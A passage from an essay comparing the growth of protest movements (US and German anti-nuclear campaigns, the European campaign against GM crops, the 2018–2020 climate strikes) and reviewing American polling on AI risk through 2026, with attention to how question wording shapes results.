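| March 28, 1981 | Harrisburg, Pennsylvania | About 7,000 |

The New York crowd was ten times as large as the largest one at Seabrook, and the whole increase came within six months of the accident. Measured from June 1978, though, turnout doubled every four and a half months, not much slower than it had before the accident. The comparison is rough, because it is harder to keep doubling a crowd of 20,000 than one of 200, and a rally in New York is easier to reach than a building site in New Hampshire. But the movement was clearly already growing fast when the accident happened.

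The accident changed opinion much less than it changed turnout. Louis Harris regularly polled Americans on whether they wanted more nuclear plants, according to a review of his polls in Resources. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident, by one point just after it, and by 19 points in August. Opponents pulled ahead twice in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points. The share of Americans calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points, to 30%. Sympathy for the antinuclear movement grew by four points in a year.

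So the accident seems mainly to have brought out people who already agreed with the movement, much as the nuclear freeze campaign did a few years later. Resources suggests that opinion moved so little partly because it had begun to turn against nuclear power in the months before. The accident was also ambiguous because nobody had visibly come to harm. Supporters could conclude that the safety systems had worked, while opponents thought Pennsylvania had been lucky.

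The protesters won little from the federal government. President Carter met the march's organizers and told them the country's reactors had to keep running. The more militant groups wanted to close every plant for good, which only 15 to 20% of Americans supported. A larger share, 67 to 75%, would have accepted a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. Fuel shortages also made it harder to persuade people to give up a source of energy. In poll after poll in 1979, Americans named the shortages as the country's most important problem after inflation, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

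The movement then shrank. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear protesters mark Pennsylvania mishap* reported that about 7,000 people marched in Harrisburg on the accident's second anniversary. Many activists moved on to the freeze campaign. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. For the first time, a majority of Americans (62%) opposed new nuclear plants, and opposition stayed high for years. Yet the notable protests at Seabrook that year led to only dozens of arrests, compared with more than 1,400 in 1977.

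Three Mile Island drew huge crowds of protesters in the United States but changed public opinion only slightly, and mostly temporarily. Chernobyl had a lasting effect on American opinion, yet few people protested. The most likely reason for the difference is that hundreds of active groups could charter buses to protests in 1979, and most of those groups were no longer active by 1986. Distance must also have mattered, since Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor on another continent. Americans also had fewer planned plants left to fight by 1986.

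### Germany after Fukushima

The German movement did not fade in the same way. The Green Party, which grew partly out of the site protests, entered parliament in 1983. Fallout from Chernobyl later reached Germany, and officials told parents not to let their children play outside. The Social Democrats, one of the country's two largest parties, had been divided over nuclear power but then came out for ending it. Germany approved no new plants after that. The Social Democrats and Greens formed a government in 1998 and negotiated with the industry, and a law that took effect in 2002 required all reactors to close over about twenty years.

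In 2009 a coalition of Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats took office, and the next year it extended the lives of Germany's reactors by 8 to 14 years. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. On March 11, 2011, less than six months after the extension, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

The day after the accident, about 60,000 people formed a human chain from Stuttgart to a nearby nuclear plant, according to dpa Picture-Alliance's *Anti-nuclear demonstrations in Germany*. Deutsche Welle's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained* puts the number at more than 40,000 and the length of the chain at 45 kilometers. The organizers had planned the protest before the accident, to oppose Merkel's extension.

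On March 26, between 200,000 and 250,000 people marched in several cities. The next day, Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl lies, held an election. The Christian Democrats had governed there for 58 years, according to *More than 200,000 Germans march against nuclear power* (2011). They lost power, and the state got Germany's first Green premier.

Merkel had already shut the seven oldest reactors. On June 30, sixteen weeks after the accident, the lower house voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the rest by 2022. Most of the opposition came from the Left party, which wanted a faster phaseout, according to Deutsche Welle's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011). Sigmar Gabriel, who led the Social Democrats, complained that his party had put up with "30 years of abuse" before the government adopted its view. The upper house cleared the law on July 8. The last three reactors closed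 in April 2023, a few months after the deadline.

Sixteen weeks is very fast, but the law mostly restored the timetable that Merkel's government had just abandoned. The parties had already debated the details, and the industry had once agreed to a similar schedule. A country starting from nothing would have needed far longer to write such a law. The historian Uekoetter (2012) rejects the idea that Fukushima ended nuclear energy in Germany, because the industry had been in decline there for more than thirty years.

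In one American poll, 38% said that the Fukushima accident in Japan made them less likely to support new nuclear plants at home, while 57% said it had no effect. A rally against California's Diablo Canyon plant drew 300 people in April 2011, compared with 40,000 in June 1979.

Differences in public opinion explain part of the contrast. More than 80% of Germans opposed nuclear power, according to Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power*, while American support for new plants had reached 70% in a 2010 poll. But the German movement had helped create that opposition over several decades, so opinion cannot be treated as a separate cause. News of a distant accident also affects countries differently. After Three Mile Island, 82% of Germans said they had followed the reports closely and 97% of the French had heard of the accident, but Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the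 World* reports that its effect on support for nuclear power differed a good deal between countries. In 2011 the German movement also had a new grievance and an election two weeks away.

### Modified crops in Europe, 1996 to 1999

European campaigners against GM crops had no accident involving the crops to point to. From the 1980s, groups such as the German Greens warned that changing the genes of food plants might be unsafe, but most people had never heard of the technology. *Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of how the campaign succeeded, is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Its author has taken part in protests against AI and wanted to know whether they could work, so its more hopeful comparisons may be biased. The European dates and figures are less likely to be affected.

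The first step toward opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops was an unrelated food scandal. In March 1996 the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first GM soybeans reached Europe from the United States that year, and consumers now had to trust official assurances about them too. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, which put tampering with nature on the front pages.

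As newspapers covered GM food more often and more critically, opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain, and from 51% to 81% in Greece. *Go Mobilize* attributes the rise more to the hostile tone of the coverage than to its amount. GM food was also easy to reject because it saved shoppers very little money. Europeans were much more supportive of genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see the benefits.

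National governments acted next. Since 1990 a European Union directive had required official approval for each GM crop, so politicians could already block a crop by refusing approval. In 1997 several countries banned crops that the EU had approved. Green parties sat in some of these governments, and campaigners needed to win over only one government at a time.

Meanwhile Friends of the Earth and other groups handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped them in March 1998, and other large European chains and food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999. Supermarkets lost little by switching, and once its rivals had switched, a chain had good reason not to be the last. These decisions came after the first national bans, so they cannot have started the political shift, but ministers could see from them that consumers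 were leaning against GM food.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all new approvals until the Union had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM products. Ministers needed 62 of their 87 weighted votes to approve a crop, and the five countries held 30, which left the others five votes short. The European Commission could legally have approved crops itself when the ministers deadlocked, but chose not to. The resulting moratorium lasted for several years and is called "de facto" because no law imposed it. Biotechnology companies came to support tighter common rules because the mixture of national bans was worse for them.

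The campaign managed this without big marches. *Go Mobilize* found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Instead, small groups made the news with actions such as dressing as superheroes to occupy the offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company.

Activists could also attack the fields where companies were testing crops. Of 50 such attacks in Britain, 33 were secret, which suggests that the aim was more to make trials expensive than to get publicity. Protecting one wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the moratorium must explain much of the drop, since companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

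The campaign's speed is not evidence that it was right. The scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as other foods, and critics regard Europe's rules as a harmful mistake.

The dates for the three movements are as follows.

| | Nuclear power, United States | Nuclear power, Germany | GM crops, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First organized warning | 1958 | 1971 | 1980s |
| Takeoff | August 1976 | February 1975 | 1996 |
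| Peak mobilization | September 23, 1979 | March 26, 2011 | No mass marches |
| First binding law | 1976 (California only) | 2002 | 1997 (national bans) |

In the United States, the warning was a local campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, which began in 1958 and forced the utility to abandon the project in 1964. On a strict reading, the 1990 directive would count as Europe's first binding law on GM crops. It would then resemble the American pollution acts of the 1960s, which were unremarkable early laws that became very useful once the public got involved.

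### The same crops in the United States

Americans had an early warning about GM crops too. In 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued to stop the first outdoor test of a GM bacterium, and delayed it for several years. But no mass opposition followed when farmers began planting GM soybeans and corn widely in 1996. By 2018 American farmers were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe.

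National culture is a weak explanation, because the United States was more cautious than Europe about various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Americans demanded strict rules on pesticides and car exhaust.

Differences in circumstances explain more. The United States had no BSE scandal in the 1990s, so its food regulators kept the public's trust. They had also decided that existing laws were enough and that GM food needed no special label, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it. That made a supermarket boycott hard to organize. American farmers liked the new seeds and had planted them on about half of the country's soybean land by 1999, while many European farmers joined the campaign against GM crops.

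American campaigners also had fewer places to apply pressure. Federal agencies made the decisions, and no state could delay the others as Denmark or Greece could in the European Union. *Go Mobilize* cites a study of lobbying which found that in Europe companies and citizens' groups each succeeded about 60% of the time, while in the United States companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003.

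The closest American equivalent to a trigger event came in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and the corn's maker withdrew it, but no mass movement formed. The quick recall left campaigners with no product to target, and investigators never confirmed that anyone had fallen ill. American campaigners also lacked an angry public, labels that would help shoppers boycott GM food, and a government willing to block approvals. Europeans had all three by 1999, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

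## The climate strikes, 2018 to 2020

On August 20, 2018, Greta Thunberg, aged 15, skipped school to sit alone outside the Swedish parliament in Stockholm and call on politicians to act on climate change. Thirteen months later, organizers counted 7.6 million people at a week of climate strikes in 185 countries. Earth Day in 1970 may have drawn more people after a shorter build-up, though some of them took part through school assemblies. No earlier street campaign against nuclear weapons or nuclear power had grown as fast, and none had social media.

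### From one striker to 7.6 million

The strikes started slowly, as Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues recount in *Protest for a future*. People in a few other Swedish cities copied Thunberg in the autumn. On November 2, people joined in 19 places around Sweden, and others joined abroad. The movement took its name, Fridays for Future, from a Twitter hashtag.

The first global strike, on March 15, 2019, drew more than 1.6 million people. In Stockholm, the weekly protests had attracted a couple of hundred people at most. One of the strike's main organizers there hoped for more than 1,000 but expected fewer. Between 3,000 and 5,000 turned out in cold rain.

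The movement also called on adults to join the strikes of September 20–27. The total of 7.6 million participants comes from a press release by the campaign group 350.org, *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). The national figures it lists, led by 1.5 million for Italy and 1.4 million for Germany, add up to only about 6.4 million, so the rest must have come from places it does not list. The total may also count people twice if they went to two protests that week. Official figures for Germany were not available, according to Clean Energy Wire. Press estimates for Berlin ranged from 80,000 to 100,000, while academics who surveyed the crowd there estimated 100,000 to 270,000.

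Growing from one person to 7.6 million takes about 23 doublings, or one every two and a half weeks on average. But the growth was very uneven, and up to March numbers doubled about every ten days. That rate exaggerates the movement's early growth, because one more person is enough to double a strike of one. Yet even if 10,000 people had been striking worldwide in early November, which is probably an overestimate, numbers would have doubled every 18 days until March.

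From March to September, turnout grew 4.75 times, a doubling time of a little under three months, but this compares one day in March with a whole week in September. In *Over 4 million join the global climate strike*, organizers claimed just over four million for September 20 alone, which gives a doubling time of nearly five months. American protests against nuclear power doubled slightly faster than that in 1978 and 1979, though with far smaller crowds.

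Academic teams estimated the crowds in seven cities at both strikes. The September figures come from *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues.

| City | March 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 15,000–25,000 | 100,000–270,000 |
| Stockholm | 3,000–5,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Florence | 10,000–30,000 | 50,000 |
| Vienna | 15,000–25,000 | 30,000 |
| Brussels | 30,000–35,000 | 15,000 |
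| Warsaw | 6,700 | 12,000 |
| Malmö | 600–650 | 1,500 |

Using the middle of each range, we find that turnout in the median city grew about 2.4 times, half as much as the organizers' worldwide total. In Brussels it fell by more than half. The table may understate the growth, because the teams surveyed only one demonstration per city and some cities held several that week. But it suggests that much of the increase came from a few very large crowds and from protests in new places.

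### Old groundwork, new recruits

By 2018, scientists and campaigners had been working on climate change for three decades. The United Nations set up its climate panel, the IPCC, in 1988. Environmental groups formed the Climate Action Network in 1989, a reasonable date for the first organized warning. Swedes had protested in waves since the climate talks of November 2006. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* cites Greta Thunberg as evidence that a single teenager can set off a mass movement, but also notes these decades of preparation. Her case is weak evidence about lone protesters in general, because people rarely remember the ones nobody joined.

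The older organizations did little of the recruiting among pupils. Fewer than 10% of the school students whom Wahlström and colleagues surveyed in March gave money to an environmental group or were active in one, compared with 35% of the adults. About 38% of the students had never demonstrated before, whereas first-timers usually make up around 10% of a protest. The older organizations had, however, spread the knowledge that made the strikers' demand familiar, and by September, 820 civil society organizations and 73 trade unions were supporting the strikes.

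Schools did the recruiting that a membership organization would normally do, and a pupil whose whole class was leaving had to decide whether to stay behind. Among students who were personally invited, about 70% were invited by a friend, half by a schoolmate and 17% by a teacher. About 72% had invited somebody themselves. Fewer than 3% came alone, compared with about 20% of adults.

The act was also easy to copy. A strike needed only one person, a placard and a public building, and anyone who missed one Friday could join the next. A pupil who took part missed some lessons and might be reprimanded, which was much less than students had risked in the 1960 sit-ins at Southern lunch counters.

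Social media mattered, though less than the movement's reputation suggests. About 34% of the students named it as the main way they had learned of the March protest, while 55% named people they knew. Friends had also recruited one another to the sit-ins of 1960. Social media probably helped most in first bringing the idea to each country, which the survey could not measure. The survey also undercounts the youngest strikers, because the researchers did not survey children under 14 and teenagers were less likely to complete the online questionnaire.

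An IPCC report in October 2018 found that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. This gave campaigners a deadline that most of the strikers would live to see. Thunberg had begun her strike seven weeks before the report, but nearly all of the strikes' growth came after it.

### Extinction Rebellion's ten days in London

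Extinction Rebellion (XR) launched publicly in London's Parliament Square on October 31, 2018. Its founders, experienced activists, wanted the government to "tell the truth" about climate change, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and let citizens' assemblies decide how. They planned to fill the jails with peaceful lawbreakers until ministers gave in. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) reports that they had read research suggesting a campaign can succeed if 3.5% of the population takes part. By the organizers' count, about 0.5% of Britons joined the climate strikes in September 2019.

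From April 15, 2019, XR blocked Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other sites in central London for ten days. Police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people. Saunders and her colleagues later watched 144 of the protesters in court, and only two had a previous conviction for protest. But the protesters were unrepresentative of the public. In surveys at the April and October protests, 85% of participants had a degree, and almost none supported the Conservatives, who were then in government. XR had mostly found people who already agreed with it and persuaded them to break the law.

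### How much did the protests change British opinion?

The pollster YouGov regularly asks Britons to pick from a list the three most important issues facing the country. In late 2017, 9% chose the environment. By early April 2019, 17% did, Barasi (2019) reports in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*. The figure was 24% on April 29–30, just after the blockades, and 27% in early June, according to YouGov's *It is now seen as the third most pressing issue facing the nation*. The share had risen by eight points in about sixteen months and then by ten in seven weeks.

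The figure was still at 17% a month after the first global school strike, so that strike probably did little to change British opinion by itself. Something in the second half of April did more, but it is hard to tell what, because Thunberg visited London and the BBC broadcast a climate documentary by David Attenborough during the same ten days.

To isolate XR's effect, the 2022 study *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* compared people who happened to answer a national survey before the blockades with people who answered later. The results suggest that attitudes became greener. The comparison rules out slow trends, but it cannot separate the effect of the blockades from that of the documentary or the visit. Other research, reported by The Independent, found that people protest more when public attention is already high, and that a surge in protest then raises attention for some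 months. The number of protesters seemed to matter more than the number of arrests, which casts some doubt on XR's strategy of seeking arrests.

The rise lasted longer than most. After the floods of early 2014, 23% of Britons picked the environment, but that figure halved within two weeks. Concern in 2019, however, was concentrated among the better-off. In Ipsos' *Brexit continues as Britain’s biggest concern* (2019), 20% named the environment without prompting, the highest level since 1990, but the share was 32% in the top social grades and 7% in the bottom ones. People were also more willing to support the goal than to change their own habits. In polls by Sky Data, 60% approved of XR's 2025 target, but only 28% said they would give up flying or fly much less.

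### The emergency declaration, the net-zero law and the Green vote

On May 1, 2019, six days after the blockades ended, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, proposed the motion, which was not binding, and members approved it without a vote. Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* points out that the declaration met one of XR's three demands. The timing and wording make a link to the protests very likely.

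On June 27, 2019, the government raised the target in Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 from an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 to net zero. In The Independent's *So what if Extinction Rebellion isn’t popular?*, XR offers the law as evidence that its methods work. But in mid-October 2018, just after the IPCC's report and two weeks before XR's launch, the government had already asked its official climate advisers to review the target. They recommended net zero on May 2, 2019. Theresa May, who was about to step down as prime minister, also had an interest in leaving a legacy.

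So the protests probably sped up a process they had not started and made it easier to finish, since few politicians wanted to oppose the target that June. The American pollution laws of 1970 had followed the same pattern. XR had asked for a target date of 2025, but the law set it at 2050.

Green parties did well in the European elections of May 2019. The German Greens won 20.5% of the vote, nearly twice their share in 2014. Green European Journal's *What happened to Germany’s climate movement* says the strikes "likely contributed". But the Greens had already roughly doubled their vote in two German state elections in October 2018, before German pupils began striking. In Sweden, where the strikes began, the Green vote in the European elections still fell from 15% to under 12%.

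There is better evidence that protests changed what politicians talked about. Climate Emergency Fund's *Literature Review* (2026) describes a study by Lennart Schürmann, who found that German legislators posted about climate change and raised it in parliament more often when Fridays for Future held more protests in their districts. The Fund pays for climate protests, so it has a reason to pick encouraging studies. On September 20, the day of the largest strike, the German government also announced a climate package, which the strikers called a disaster.

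The four dates for the movement are:

- First organized warning: 1989.
- Takeoff: November 2018.
- Peak mobilization: September 20–27, 2019.
- First binding law: June 27, 2019, in Britain (2008 on a strict reading).

The British law came less than eight months after takeoff, and before the biggest strikes.

### Turnout falls, and attention follows

German turnout began to fall before the pandemic. According to Arab News' *School strike for climate*, about 630,000 people demonstrated on November 29, 2019, less than half of September's figure. The drop might have been temporary, since late November is a poor time for a march. But in early 2020, governments banned gatherings and closed schools, and the movement lost both its crowds and the network that had brought them together.

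The movement never regained its earlier size. In September 2024, Fridays for Future counted 75,000 people across Germany, according to TerraDaily, down from 1.4 million five years earlier. On average, turnout had halved about every fourteen months. Other causes kept people away after the pandemic ended. The original strikers had left school and had rent to pay, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rising prices dominated the news, and many activists were disappointed that millions of marchers had won so little. The war in Gaza also divided the movement, and DW suggests that Thunberg's statements about it may have been the most serious blow in Germany.

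Public attention lasted longer than the crowds. Each month, Ipsos asks Britons to name the important issues facing the country, without offering a list. The figures from 2021 and April 2026 come from Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), and the last figure comes from *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026).

| Date | Named the environment or climate change |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | 20% |
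| November 2021 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 5% |
| August 2026 | 13% |

The peak came two years after the largest strikes, while Britain was hosting a UN climate summit in Glasgow. The summit and its news coverage are the most likely immediate cause, though the strikes may have helped make the summit matter to people. Ipsos switched from home visits to telephone interviews in 2020, which makes the first two figures slightly harder to compare. The August 2026 figure came during a 37-day heatwave, and even then 42% of people named immigration. By November, climate was outside the top five issues, according to Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026).

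People's concern about climate change held up much better than its rank among their worries. In Climate Outreach's *Climate and nature* (2025), 74% of Britons called climate change an important issue. Across 31 countries, an average of 59% say their country should do more about it, but climate ranks only eleventh among the world's worries in Ipsos' *People and Climate Change*.

Governments have been able to retreat from climate policy. Osborne (2025) reports in *Protesters call on Germany to wake up to climate change* that Germany's government planned to slow the growth of renewable energy and drill for more gas. President Trump left the Paris climate agreement even though 64% of registered voters in the United States opposed the decision, according to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Legal targets have been harder to abandon than the policies for meeting them,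 and Germany is still committed to becoming climate neutral by 2045.

The movement's methods and contacts have also stayed in use after its crowds shrank. Schürmann told the Green European Journal that later protests against the far right built on the strikers' network. Butland (2026) reports in *School Strike* that about 50,000 German pupils skipped school in March 2026 to oppose conscription.

Climate rallies in Germany that April drew more people than one of the movement's leaders had expected. But in August, after record temperatures, forest fires and 12,500 heat-related deaths in the country, only a few hundred people protested outside the chancellor's office, according to DW's *In Germany record heat meets climate action fatigue* (2026). A recent survey had found that 80% of Germans worried about climate change. The political scientist Sebastian Haunss told DW he was surprised the summer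 had not set off larger protests. He thought a pivotal event could still bring crowds back at any moment. But Fridays for Future had by then given way to many small local groups that worked mostly out of public view.

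## What polls show about AI since 2022

In early June 2026, 27% of American voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In September, a Politico poll found that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival.

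The pollsters asked three different questions, so these figures do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. People can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. To see a trend, we need a question that pollsters have repeated in the same words.

### Worry about human extinction since 2023

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November, 43% were concerned, and the share who were not at all concerned had risen from 17% to 23%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were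 concerned in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024 that used almost the same wording.

Worry about extinction seems to have fallen by ten points in the twenty months after ChatGPT became famous. Chance could almost explain the first three points of that drop, but not all ten.

Worry has since risen again among liberals, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their change alone would add nearly five points to the national figure, so it has probably passed its 2023 level.

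YouGov's wording lets people say they are concerned either because they think extinction is fairly likely or because it would be terrible, however unlikely. The series can still track changes in worry, but it is a poor guide to how many people expect extinction. The 27% in June 2026 is a better measure of that.

### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of these people, 1,241 answered both surveys. The comparison is unusually reliable because few of the changes can come from a different mix of respondents.

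General opinion of AI hardly changed between the two surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. Only 17% expected a positive effect in the first survey and 18% in the second. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

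The share of people who opposed building new data centers in their area did rise, from 49% in the first survey to 61% four months later. Allowing for sampling error, that rise was between 7 and 17 points. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while support fell from 21% to 14%.

Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, the magazine that ran the June poll, said that public opinion on AI was still forming and that nothing about it was stable. The Annenberg surveys suggest she was partly right. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Many people therefore changed their minds within four months, but they moved in both directions and the national figures stayed about the same.

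### The polls of September 2026

In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. News organizations and campaigners published several polls over the next few weeks.

In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) rounds up to two-thirds. Many of them were far from certain, since *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents were "almost certain" and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Only 26% thought that AI executives' warnings were a marketing stunt.

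The public was less united on what to do about AI risk. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that companies should pause its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, because people who want slower development have to pick a side when a poll offers only a pause or continued development. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a third September poll, in which half of registered voters said AI was moving too fast.

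Nobody can tell from these polls how much the resignation and Amodei's essay changed opinion, because Politico and CBS had no earlier results for the same questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, describes a rapid rise in concern. The Annenberg surveys found no rise in general pessimism up to July, so if YouGov is right, much of the increase probably came in late summer.

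### Who paid, and how they asked

Groups that want stricter rules on AI pay for many of the polls about it. The survey Gold describes was run for an organization that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in New York, in which he was a leading target of the AI industry's campaign spending. The survey's headline finding was that both Democratic and Republican voters want the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Few people would choose the billionaires, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh AI policy against other things they value.

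*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave the development of nuclear and biological weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Of those polled, 63% said yes and 17% said no. A person who thought such misuse was merely possible would have to answer yes, and the question gave frightening examples to people who had none in mind.

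A condition in a question can have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought such AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to install good safeguards can agree without being worried.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, briefed respondents before asking for their opinion (AIPI, 2026). It told them that government experts were testing advanced models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and it included supporters' arguments in the question. A briefing helps people who have never thought about the subject, but their answers then partly reflect what they just read.

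| Pollster or sponsor | Date | What people had to agree with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain (The Argument) | June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | They are concerned that AI may end the human race | 46% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Significant harm is very likely without safeguards | About 50% |
| Demand Progress | September 2025 | AI could be used in dangerous ways, such as making weapons | 63% |
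| Politico, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The highest figure in the table comes from a university and the lowest from a magazine, so wording matters more here than sponsorship. Polls that campaigners did not run also find support for safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and few people will tell an interviewer that they prefer less safety.

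Even simple questions about whether people like AI get different results. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 26% viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a Fox News poll the same year, 43% viewed it favorably and 54% unfavorably. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents gave neither answer, compared with 3% of Fox's. NBC probably made it easier to stay neutral, and many of those who had to choose in the Fox poll seem to have answered favorably.

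### What people worry about

Annenberg asked how AI was likely to affect thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents answered about seven of them in the first survey and six in the second, so small differences between the rows selected here mean little.

| AI's expected impact on | Negative, all adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 74% | 65% |
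| Children's safety online | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 66% | 50% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 57% | 45% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 58% | 37% |
| Mental health and well-being | 48% | 52% | 46% |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| Medical research and discoveries | 16% | 17% | 13% |

Medical research was the only one of the thirteen areas where more people expected good than harm, with 57% expecting a positive impact.

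Americans worry more about jobs in general than about their own. While 58% expected AI to be bad for employment, 41% of workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). That was 29% of all adults. In the survey from late 2024, 72% were not concerned about this, so at most 28% were. The two surveys differ in wording, but they provide no evidence that personal fear for jobs grew much in between.

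In February and March, 38% of people told Annenberg they expected AI to have a negative impact on household utility costs, but 26% weren't sure, a larger share than for almost any other area it asked about. Annenberg did not repeat the question in the summer, after opposition to data centers had jumped, so these figures may be out of date.

None of Annenberg's thirteen areas covered humans losing control of AI, but other polls suggest that fewer people worry about this than about more familiar harms. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarized his university's poll by saying Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, while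 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Younger people are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and 69% of the younger group expected it to hurt jobs. Among people who used AI often, 29% were pessimistic, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. People who dislike AI presumably avoid it, so this gap does not show that using AI reassures people.

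People who are more familiar with AI may even be more afraid of the worst harm it could do. In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. People rated their own knowledge, so some who claimed to know a great deal may just have followed alarming news closely.

There is less evidence for Europe. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, found mixed feelings about AI, leaning perhaps toward concern. It suggested that both the British and American publics might be more concerned than optimistic. Most people in Europe and North America did not expect AI to replace them at work in the next few years, but they generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to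 lower it. Europeans, like Americans, thus seem to distinguish between their own jobs and everyone else's. When Ipsos asked Britons in November 2026 to name the biggest issues facing their country, immigration and inflation came first.

### A small partisan gap that is growing

Until recently, Americans' feelings about AI differed little by party. In October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking measured sixteen concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on the overall level of concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Together, all the personal characteristics it tested explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. In YouGov's 2023 polling, liberals and conservatives were also within three points of each other on concern about AI causing human extinction, with conservatives slightly more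 worried.

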